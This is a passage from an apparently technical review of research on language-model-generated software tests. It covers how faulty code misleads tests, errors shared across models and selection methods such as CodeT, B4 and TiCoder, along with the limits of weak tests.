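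With the faulty code in the prompt, more tests confirmed the bug (3.84%, "misguided") than exposed it (2.98%, "effective"). With the repaired code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. The percentages are small partly because most tests of a method don't trigger its bug.

Reasoning models wrote misguided tests from faulty code more often than the other models did (4.61% against 2.94%), and they also made better use of the repaired code. Across all the models, the share of misguided tests from faulty code correlated at 0.72 with the share of effective tests from repaired code. A model that is good at working out what code does can apparently do so for faulty code too. Huang and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's programming skill and how easily code misled it, but they used older models and the broader measure of accuracy.

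Zhao and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that three open models gave to finished tests. DeepSeek-V3 gave misguided tests an average log probability of −1.21 per token (a word or part of a word) when shown the faulty code, and −1.31 when shown the repaired code. Each token was therefore about 10% more probable on average with the faulty code, a modest difference that compounds over a whole test.

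Their remedy is to have the model describe what the method is meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code removed. On average, models exposed the bug in 73 of the 318 methods this way, compared with 45 when they saw the code. Giving them both the description and the code raised the figure only to 52. Removing the code without adding a description gave 55, so hiding the code accounted for much of the benefit.

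The model writes the description from the faulty code, so the description can contain the same bug. On average, models still wrote at least one misguided test for 48 of the methods, down from 62.

### Tests before code, or after it

Programmers often ask a model for a program and then for tests in the same conversation, so by default the model sees its own code when it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how this affects the tests, using Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

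1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench.
2. The researchers kept programs that ran but returned wrong outputs, and removed those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests.
3. For each task, they kept the one wrong program that failed the fewest tests.
4. The model wrote tests either in the conversation that already contained this program or in a new one that contained only the task description.
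5. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

Tests written in the new conversation detected 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. All five models detected more faults in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 points. Pasting the program into a fresh prompt next to the description was just as harmful, lowering detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the program lowered it by just another 1.9 points.

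The researchers tried three common ways of making a model more careful: having it summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct its own tests. With all three, detection remained more than 13 points below that of tests written from the description alone. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they still caught fewer faults.

Coverage was nearly the same under most of the methods, and tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others. The models that saw the code were therefore choosing suitable inputs but writing the wrong expected outputs. This agrees with Hamidi and colleagues' finding that models detect more faults when they can't see the program.

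Konstantinou and colleagues recommend keeping the description, the code and the tests apart, and not relying only on tests that a model writes after the code. Their result supports separation more than any particular order, because a model writing tests in a new conversation gets the same prompt whether or not the program is finished. They did not try writing the tests first and then the code in the same conversation, where a wrong test could mislead the model as it writes the code.

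Leaving out the code led to better tests even when the description was vague. On MBPP, the researchers weakened the descriptions in three ways, for example by making the wording less precise. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

With separation, the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of the tests that missed a fault had no input that triggered it, and the researchers had picked faults that were hard to trigger. In other cases the model may have made the same mistake twice without seeing its first attempt. The experiment used only wrong programs, so it doesn't measure how often tests written from the description would reject a correct one.

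### Why seeing the code can also help

Xiong and colleagues found that models wrote more accurate tests when they saw a correct program than when they saw an incorrect one. On the 126 problems that GPT-3.5-turbo solved on some attempts and not others, its tests were 75.39% accurate beside a correct program and 68.52% accurate beside an incorrect one. All 11 models in the study did better beside correct programs, though StarCoder's difference was only about one point. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote more accurate tests overall when it saw its own program, which appears to be evidence against shared mistakes, but that result combines correct and incorrect programs.

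Showing a model the code can therefore raise the average accuracy of its tests while making them less accurate for wrong programs, the only ones with errors to catch. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and its tests are 75% accurate when it writes them without seeing the code, 90% when it sees a correct program and 50% when it sees a wrong one. Showing the code raises average accuracy from 75% to 82%, but accuracy for the 20 wrong programs falls from 75% to 50%.

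The way a system uses tests can also make copied mistakes less harmful. Xiong and colleagues changed CodeT so that the model saw one of its own programs each time it wrote tests. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this raised the share of HumanEval+ problems solved from 69.25% to 72.45%. Giving less weight to the later tests in each batch, which are less accurate, raised it further, to 73.47%. The four smallest models did slightly worse when they saw their own programs, probably because those programs were nearly always wrong.

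The gain for the larger models is consistent with Konstantinou and colleagues' result because CodeT pools its tests. The model wrote 100 programs with five tests for each, and every program was then run against all the tests. If one program has an unusual mistake, the tests copied from it are a small minority. In a normal conversation there is only one program, and all the tests come from a model that has just read it. Pooling doesn't help if most of the programs make the same mistake.

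### Programmers who failed together

Long before language models, engineers relied on separately written programs making independent mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by comparing two versions and assuming that any output they agreed on was right. Voting over model-written programs relies on the same reasoning.

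Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a version that had already been through several million.

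The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures were independent, the chance that two or more would fail on the same test would be

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would fail together on about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

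Some of the causes were ordinary gaps in knowledge. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the task description, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They also suggested that testing may remove the individual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, wrong programs that survive a first round of tests are more likely to agree with one another than wrong programs in general.

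Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and showed that the gain in reliability is smaller than the theory predicts, not that there is none. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused the critics of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) takes the experiment as background for using AI agents in place of the programmers, and notes that later work by Hatton found useful gains even without independence.

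### Mistakes that different models have in common

One model could write the program and another the tests, which would help if the two made different mistakes. The broadest measurements of shared mistakes come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

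Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of that agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others, treating the judge's own answers as correct. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever it matched the judge's. Similarly, a test passes a wrong program when both contain the same error.

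Newer studies in other fields found even stronger agreement between models' mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

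These figures don't apply directly to code. Two models are less likely to agree on a wrong output by accident when they write programs, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong answers and often one written to be tempting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues that research on generated code has mostly measured whether programs are correct, varied and well written, which doesn't show whether they fail independently. It proposes measuring whether programs fail on the same inputs and how much combining them improves reliability.

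Almost half of the wrong answers from the four-model panel described earlier were unanimous, which suggests that different models can share mistakes. A second model is still worth using for tests because it can start without the first model's code. But it may read an unclear sentence the same way, and choosing a stronger model may not make that less likely.

### Asking the user about a test

If the program and the tests rest on the same misreading, running them against each other can't reveal it. The correction has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is the person who wrote the description. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, built a system called TiCoder that asks that person about individual tests:

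1. A model writes a set of programs and a set of tests from the description.
2. TiCoder picks one test and asks the user whether it is right.
3. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" is for tests that make no sense, such as one that asks for the square root of a negative number where the function doesn't allow it.
4. After a yes, TiCoder removes every program that fails the test. After a no, it removes every program that passes it.
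5. It ranks the remaining programs and asks about another test, up to a set number of questions.
6. It returns the remaining programs in order, together with the tests that the user approved.

One MBPP task is to write a function that returns `True` if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed. TiCoder might ask the user whether `aa_bb_cc` should give `True`. The user wants exactly two sequences and says no, so TiCoder discards every program that accepts three. It then asks about `aa_bb`, and the user says yes.

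A wrong test is useful in TiCoder because when the user rejects it, TiCoder removes the programs that share its mistake. If all the programs share it, TiCoder can end up with an empty list, which is better for the user than a wrong program that passes all its tests.

With OpenAI's Codex, one question raised pass@1 by 22.5 points on MBPP and 24.8 on HumanEval, and five questions raised it by 37.7 and 54.0. TiCoder found at least one test that matched the user's intention for 87% of MBPP tasks and 96% of HumanEval tasks, after fewer than two questions on average.

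The model is long out of date, and stronger models leave less room for gains of that size. Lahiri and colleagues also simulated the user with the reference solutions, so the answers were always right. A real person would sometimes approve a wrong test, especially if checking the output took a long calculation. The tests shown to the user also have to cover the case the model misunderstood, because confirming only easy tests gives the system no information about that case.

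### Using given examples as fixed points

Some descriptions include trusted example inputs and outputs. *BACE* treats these examples as correct and everything the model writes as possibly wrong. It gives each program and each generated test a *belief*, which is the estimated probability that the program or test is correct. These beliefs start at 0.2 and change as the programs run on the tests.

How much a pass should raise the belief in a program depends on three probabilities:

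- α: a correct program passes a wrong test
- β: a wrong program passes a correct test
- γ: a wrong program passes a wrong test

The last of these covers shared errors. If *b* is the current belief in the test, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

(b + α(1 − b)) / (βb + γ(1 − b))

The top line is the chance that a correct program would pass, and the bottom line is the chance that a wrong one would.

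Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. For a new test with a belief of 0.2, the top and bottom are both 0.28, so a pass has no effect. For a test with a belief of 0.8, they are 0.82 and 0.22, so a pass multiplies the odds by about 3.7 and raises the belief in a new program from 20% to 48%. If the belief in the test is only 0.1, a pass lowers the belief in the program, because a wrong program is then more likely to pass than a correct one.

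BACE fixes its belief in the given examples at 1. Its belief in a program drops to zero if the program fails one of them, since a correct program can't fail a correct test. In each round, BACE first updates its beliefs about the programs using the examples, then its beliefs about the generated tests using the programs, and finally its beliefs about the programs using the generated tests. This order lets the trusted examples influence the beliefs before the doubtful tests do.

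On LiveCodeBench problems from after March 2025, BACE solved more than CodeSIM, a system that relies on reasoning and the given examples without generating tests. The lead was 2.5 points with GPT-5-mini, 5.0 with GPT-OSS-120b and 5.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. AgentCoder, which treats its own tests as correct, did worse with GPT-OSS-120b than asking the model directly for a program. These results suggest that generated tests can help a system that allows for errors in them, but can harm one that assumes they are correct. Because the comparisons are between whole systems, they don't show how much of BACE's lead came from the fixed examples.

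BACE's formula adds up the evidence from each test as if the tests were independent, so ten tests that share one misreading count as ten pieces of evidence. Only the given examples can correct this, and there are usually one to three of them. If the only example for `below_threshold` were the list `[1, 20]` with the threshold `5`, both the correct program and the one with `>` would pass it, and no reliable evidence would distinguish them.

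## How good tests must be before they help

Using generated tests to choose among a model's programs can lower its score. CodeT raised Codex's score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, but when Lin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's tests to choose among its programs, its score on MBPP fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. These were the best tests the untrained model could write, using step-by-step reasoning and majority voting, and 47.6% of the test cases were correct.

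Part of the loss may come from the comparison itself. The 38.6% is the model's score when it writes a single program by always choosing the most likely next token. The candidate programs were sampled randomly and may be worse on average, but Lin and colleagues do not report the score of a random pick from them.

They also ranked programs only by the share of tests passed, while CodeT considers how many programs agree. In the CodeT study, ranking by tests alone also lowered the scores of the two weaker Codex models. So whether tests help depends on how they are used to rank programs as well as on the tests themselves.

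### Four unknown chances

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, looked for the best possible rule when both programs and tests may be wrong. All that such a rule has to go on is a table of passes and failures. Their small example has four programs and five tests for the task of adding two numbers:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 |
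| Program 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 |
| Program 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |
| Program 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |

Programs 1 and 2 and the first three tests are correct. This pattern could arise if program 3 multiplied the numbers instead of adding them. It would pass a correct test with the inputs 2 and 2, because their sum and product are both 4. It would also pass an incorrect test that expects 6 for the inputs 3 and 2, because that test contains the same mistake.

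Choosing the program that passes the most tests selects program 3, which is wrong. CodeT's plain product gives the first two programs 6 points each and program 3 4 points. With the square root, the scores are 4.2 and 4, so CodeT still picks a correct program.

To find out when each rule works, Chen, Hong and colleagues make three assumptions:

- All right programs pass the same tests, and these are exactly the right tests.
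- Whether one program or test is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- A wrong program's chance of passing a test depends only on whether the test is right.

Four unknown chances then describe any problem:

- *p*: a program is right
- *t*: a test is right
- *u*: a wrong program passes a right test
- *s*: a wrong program passes a wrong test

The third is high when tests are weak, and the fourth is high when programs and tests share errors. For the open model CodeGen on HumanEval, the researchers measured the four values as about 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1.

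### How accurate the tests have to be

Under these assumptions, a right program passes every right test and no wrong one, so it passes a share *t* of all the tests. A wrong program passes, on average, a share

t × u + (1 − t) × s

Counting passes favours right programs if the first share is larger than the second. Rearranged, the condition is

t > s / (s + 1 − u)

The required accuracy therefore depends on how weak the tests are and how often they share the programs' errors:

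| Wrong programs that pass a right test (*u*) | Wrong programs that pass a wrong test (*s*) | Test accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% |

The first row uses CodeGen's values. Only 30% of its tests were right, but that is twice the accuracy needed, so right programs pass more of them on average than wrong programs do. Tests can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if wrong programs rarely pass them. Weak tests that share the programs' errors may have to be right 80% of the time.

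The condition has to hold for each problem separately, which may explain Llama's loss on MBPP even though its tests look good enough on average. Its wrong programs passed only about 9% of the benchmark's own tests, and 47.6% of its generated tests were correct. If the wrong programs passed the correct generated tests at the same 9% rate, they would have to pass more than 80% of the incorrect ones to pass more tests overall than correct programs.

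But 31.4% of the test suites were entirely right, so the others averaged only about 24% accuracy. With a suite that inaccurate, counting passes favours wrong programs once they pass more than about 28% of the wrong tests. That could easily happen when the model has misread the task in both its programs and its tests. This is only a rough estimate, because Lin and colleagues did not measure how often wrong programs passed wrong tests.

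### What happens as samples grow

Even when the tests favour correct programs on average, a wrong program can pass more tests than a correct one by chance. Suppose three of ten tests are correct and the other probabilities are CodeGen's. A correct program passes three tests, while a given wrong program has about a 9% chance of passing four or more.

If a model writes ten programs and eight are wrong, the chance that at least one of the eight beats the right programs is about 52%. If it writes 100 programs and 80 are wrong, the chance is above 99.9%. The larger set makes a wrong choice more likely, even though the share of right programs is the same.

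Chen, Hong and colleagues prove this in general. With a fixed set of tests, the accuracy of counting passes falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows. Accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of right tests grows, unless wrong programs pass every right test. Anyone who ranks programs by tests alone should therefore generate more tests when they generate more programs.

CodeT behaves differently because it also counts programs. As a model writes more of them, the size of each group settles at its true share of the total. With the plain product, CodeT then succeeds if, for every wrong group,

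(share of right programs) × (tests they pass) > (share of programs in the wrong group) × (tests that group passes)

Sampling more programs brings CodeT's accuracy towards 100% when this holds, but makes the error certain when it doesn't. In the CodeT study's smallest-sum task, for example, the wrong group had more programs and passed more tests than the correct one. If those groups reflect the model's usual output, CodeT would still choose the wrong group after sampling a thousand programs.

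The third assumption makes CodeT look safer than it is. It implies that wrong programs fall into many small groups, but real programs based on the same misunderstanding end up in the same group.

Simulations with ten programs, 30 tests and CodeGen's values agreed with the theory. Adding programs helped CodeT but hurt counting, while adding tests helped counting. B4 did better than both in every simulated condition, but the simulated data followed B4's assumptions.

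### How B4 scores a group

B4 starts from the same consensus sets as CodeT. For each set, it calculates how probable the whole table of passes and failures would be if the programs in the set and the tests they pass were right and all other programs and tests were wrong.

This calculation needs the four unknown chances. B4 averages over all their possible values, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The weights are called a *prior*, because they express what is believed before any results come in. With the type of prior that the researchers chose, each average turns into a Beta function, and the four of them give the method its name. For whole numbers,

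B(a, b) = (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!

In the addition example, suppose that programs 1 and 2 are right. Programs 3 and 4 then pass right tests three times out of six and wrong tests three times out of four. The score is

B(3 + 1, 3 + 1) × B(3 + 1, 1 + 10) × B(2 + 10, 2 + 1) × B(3 + 10, 2 + 1) ≈ 1.20 × 10⁻¹²

The first two factors cover how wrong programs do on right and wrong tests. The third depends on the number of right and wrong programs, and the fourth on the number of right and wrong tests. The tens are adjustable settings. In the second factor, the 10 makes it unlikely that wrong programs pass wrong tests. In the last two, it favours larger sets.

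The same calculation gives program 3 a score of 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, about a tenth as high, and program 4 a far lower one. B4 therefore chooses program 1 or 2, by a wider margin than CodeT does.

The prior is based partly on the researchers' measurements of five models on HumanEval. The chance that a wrong program passed a wrong test was close to zero on most problems, while its chance of passing a correct test varied fairly evenly from zero to one. The researchers acknowledge that wrong programs can be more likely to pass wrong tests when a model misinterprets the problem.

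### What B4 gained

The experiments used 100 programs and 100 tests per problem on HumanEval and MBPP, and 50 of each on APPS. The researchers left out problems where all or none of the programs were right, since no rule could change the result there. The table shows some of the results, including one of the three versions of B4 they tried.

| Benchmark and model | Random program | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
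|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| HumanEval, Deepseek-Coder | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

For CodeGen and Deepseek-Coder on HumanEval, picking the program that passed the most tests did worse than picking one at random. The same tests helped when CodeT or B4 used them. CodeGen's tests met the average condition worked out above, so the failure probably came from wrong programs that passed tests by luck and from individual problems with bad tests.

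B4's advantage over CodeT was largest where correct programs were rare. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, its score was 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, and 12.0% higher on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. The largest relative gain was 50%, from 16.0% to 24.0% on the hardest APPS problems.

The researchers used HumanEval both to choose the prior and to test the method, which weakens the comparison. That can't explain the gain on APPS, where B4 did best. However, a stronger preference for large sets helped on HumanEval and MBPP but hurt on APPS, so someone with a new kind of task would not know how strong to make it. All five models are also long out of date.

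### Better calculation or better evidence

B4 treats all programs that pass the same tests as right or wrong together. This is an approximation, because under B4's own assumptions a wrong program can pass the same tests as the right ones by luck. The exact method adds up the probability of every case in which a particular program is right, then chooses the program with the highest total.

*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives an example in which B4's shortcut and the exact calculation disagree. It has four programs and two tests. One program fails both tests, two pass only the second, and one passes both. With a prior that treats all values as equally plausible, B4's shortcut gives a tie between the program that fails both tests and the one that passes both, while the exact calculation ranks the two that pass only the second test highest.

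Cai applied both calculations to 807 tables of results from earlier studies, using B4's three usual settings. The shortcut did not change the choice of program in any of the 2,421 comparisons, or in any of 4,035 comparisons on a second collection, which Cai had selected before looking at its results.

Cai also tried 80 settings, many of them far from B4's usual ones. Across these settings, the exact calculation changed 67 of 64,560 choices on the first collection and 85 of 107,600 on the second. On the first, 9 changes raised the chance of picking a right program and 19 lowered it, while on the second, 4 raised it and 5 lowered it. The other changes did not affect that chance.

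A more exact calculation therefore isn't a promising way to improve B4. Better choices would have to come from a better prior or better evidence, such as stronger tests. Cai limits this conclusion to B4's model, so a method with different assumptions could still gain from the same results.

Some evidence suggests that those assumptions are too simple. In the second collection, 571 tables included at least one program that passed the available hidden tests. In 156 of them, two such programs differed on the generated tests, although B4 assumes that correct programs never do. Some of these programs may have been wrong, since each had to pass at most eight hidden tests.

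Another of Cai's examples shows that even perfect calculation can't always identify the right program. Suppose 97% of a model's programs pass both of two tests, 1% pass only the first, 1% pass only the second, and 1% fail both. Two very different situations produce these results:

- Both tests are right, and so are 96% of the programs. The wrong programs pass each test half the time.
- Both tests are wrong, and only about 1% of the programs are right. The wrong programs pass each test about 99% of the time.

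The right choice is a program that passes both tests in the first situation and one that fails both in the second. Both situations produce the same passes and failures, so no rule that uses only these results can choose well in both. B4's usual prior gives the second situation a very low probability, which is reasonable unless the model has misread the task.

### Counting tests singly or by the suite

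Scoring the same test results less strictly may help. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares "hard" scores, which require complete agreement, with "soft" scores, which give partial credit. When counting passes, a hard score credits a program only if it passes the entire test suite, while a soft score credits it with the share of tests it passes.

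Hard scores are more sensitive to chance. Suppose two programs give the same result on 90% of all possible tests. The probability that they agree on all ten random tests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A rule that groups programs with identical results will therefore group these two about 35% of the time and separate them otherwise, though the share of tests on which they agree will usually be close to 90%.

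Menet and colleagues express this as a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the square of a score's average, divided by its variance. In this example, the ratio is about 90 for the soft score and 0.5 for the hard one. They prove that with *m* test suites, the soft score's ratio is at least *m*² times the hard score's.

That proof doesn't show that soft scores choose better programs, because a score that was nearly the same for every program would also have little noise. In the paper's data, hard counts of passes matched the true ranking slightly better than soft scores did. Stronger evidence comes from the programs each score selected. On Qiskit tasks, which involve programming quantum computers, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 42.0% when the program was picked at random, 48.5% when it was picked by the hard count and 54.1% when it was picked by the soft score.

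A soft count also did about as well as B4 or better. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with ten programs and ten test suites per task.

| How the program was chosen | BigCodeBench-Hard | LeetCode | Qiskit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 27.4% | 18.6% | 52.7% |
| B4 | 33.2% | 25.2% | 60.6% |
| Soft count of passes | 35.4% | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| At least one right program | 46.4% | 28.6% | 67.8% |

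So the simple rule that harmed CodeGen helped this newer model on every benchmark, and the quality of the tests is a likely reason. Menet and colleagues also measured the precision of Qwen3's test suites, which indicates how far a pass can be trusted. On BigCodeBench-Hard, precision was about 41%, and the soft count closed 42% of the gap between a random program and perfect selection. Precision was about 74% on LeetCode and 73% on Qiskit, where the soft count closed 65% and 69% of the gap. Selection therefore worked better on the two benchmarks with more reliable tests, though three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

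Counting the tests each program passed also beat grouping programs by their test results, for every model and benchmark in the study's main comparison. For these models, generated tests were better evidence than agreement among programs. The comparison used only passes and failures, so it doesn't cover methods that compare the programs' outputs.

A clearer task description can provide evidence that more samples or a better scoring method can't. In another experiment, Qwen3 used test results to revise its programs and tests over ten rounds. On LeetCode, whose descriptions include example inputs and outputs, its score with its own tests rose from 24.7% to 72.1%, as high as with trusted tests. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which has no such examples, its score with its own tests didn't improve and ended 31 points below its score with trusted tests.

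To check this explanation, the researchers supplemented the Qiskit tasks with descriptions of the benchmark's tests and any available examples. The gain from revision rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. The setup favored this remedy, because the added text came from the same tests that later graded the programs.

### How strong model-written tests are

Under the condition worked out earlier, the accuracy that tests need rises steeply as wrong programs pass more of the correct tests. Some benchmarks separately measure how often tests fail to catch wrong programs. They have the model write only the test inputs and run these on wrong programs written by people.

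*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 problems from 2024 contests on the website Codeforces, with 200 wrong submissions for each. In the first task, the model reads only the problem and writes inputs meant to catch as many wrong submissions as possible. In the second, it also receives one wrong program and has one attempt to write an input that makes that program fail.

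| Who wrote the inputs | Caught by 1 input | Caught by 20 inputs | Given program exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 73.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

A single test input from the best model misses about half of the wrong programs, even if its expected output is right. Twenty inputs catch nearly as many as the experts did. But the experts were almost 50 points better at studying a particular program and finding its fault, which suggests that the models succeeded by covering many kinds of input. The expert figures are approximate because they come from two people and 20 problems, but a gap that large is too large to be chance.

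The models also missed some kinds of fault more than others. Qwen3-32B's tests exposed 52.2% of the programs that returned wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. Using such tests to choose between programs may therefore favour slow ones. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Tests that catch most wrong programs may still not be good enough for selecting a correct one. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* distinguishes the *detection rate*, the share of wrong programs that a test suite catches, from *verifier accuracy*, the share of problems for which the suite catches every known wrong program. The study's smaller benchmark has 270 contest problems, with an average of about 41 wrong human submissions each. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests in the first three rows, up to 50 per problem.

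| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Random inputs, trusted outputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |
| Small model trained on SAGA's tests | 89.4% | 29.1% |

Tests with random inputs caught four in five wrong programs, but they caught every wrong program on only one problem in six. On the other problems, a system that generated enough programs might eventually write one with a fault the tests miss.

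More random tests helped less and less, because many of them caught the same faults. If each test catches a wrong program with probability *q*, and the tests' results have an average correlation of *r*, the study estimates that *n* tests are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2. Twenty tests are then worth about four independent ones and catch 77% of wrong programs. A hundred tests catch 82%, and no number of tests catches more than 83%. The study's measured detection rates levelled off in the same way.

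SAGA gets more varied tests by showing the model human-written code for each problem, including ten correct solutions, wrong submissions and their corrected versions. The model looks for special cases that the correct solutions handle and the wrong ones miss, then writes code to generate inputs for those cases. The expected outputs come from a correct solution.

SAGA's verifier accuracy was 26.1% with only the right solutions and 26.7% with only the wrong submissions, and using both worked better than using either alone. A person with a new task has neither, so SAGA is more useful for building benchmarks and training data than for choosing a program in ordinary work.

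How well tests catch human mistakes may also not predict how well they catch a model's. In the same study, the errors in model-written programs were much more alike than those in human-written ones, and tests built mainly from model output missed many human errors. Tests for choosing among a model's programs need to catch the mistakes that model usually makes. There may be fewer kinds of these mistakes, but the model may also repeat them in the tests it writes.

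Weak tests also affect the scores in this literature. When researchers submitted to LeetCode model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, the website found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Some of the programs that other studies counted as correct are probably wrong too.

### Sampling until a program passes

A model can also keep writing programs until one passes all the tests. If the tests were perfect, this would eventually solve every problem the model has any chance of solving. With weak tests, each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong program to pass.

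Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct and eight wrong ones pass on average, so the first to pass is correct about 71% of the time. If the model writes a correct program only 2% of the time, two correct programs and almost ten wrong ones pass, and the first to pass is correct about 17% of the time. Generating more programs raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that the first to pass is correct.

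*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often wrong programs pass tests, using models from GPT-4o down to much weaker ones. It accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to determine which were correct. More of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

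Extra attempts can even do more harm than good. The researchers gave each right answer one point and subtracted points for each wrong program that passed the tests, but subtracted nothing for computing. The limit that scored best was often fewer than ten attempts, and sometimes zero when a wrong program lost more points than a right one earned. Easy tasks tend to produce a passing program early, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

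People wrote the tests in that experiment, so the tests were weak but mostly right. Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens with generated tests. A right program fails a wrong test, so if a suite contains even one wrong test, every program that passes the whole suite is wrong. With Llama's best tests, 68.6% of the MBPP suites contained at least one wrong test. Sampling programs until one passed every test could not have solved those problems. Ranking programs by the share of tests they pass can still select a right one.

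Weak tests still limit newer systems. *TDD-Agent* (2026) has a model write tests before the program and then revise both. The tests improve along with the programs, but many of the remaining failures are programs with defects that the tests do not catch. Proposed remedies include planting faults in programs to find gaps in the tests, and taking the system's uncertainty into account before it accepts a program and stops.

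## Whether the findings hold for real software projects

Most of the results so far come from short functions with clear descriptions. Code in a real project depends on many other files, and its requirements are often incomplete. A test for `below_threshold` fits on one line, but a test for part of a Java project may have to load the right libraries and build several objects before it can check anything.

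Many of the tests that language models write for real projects fail. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 write tests for every class in six open-source Java projects. On average, nearly 20% of the tests did not compile, so they could not run, and almost 43% did not pass. Some of the failing tests may have been right, because the researchers judged them against the projects' existing code, which could contain bugs.

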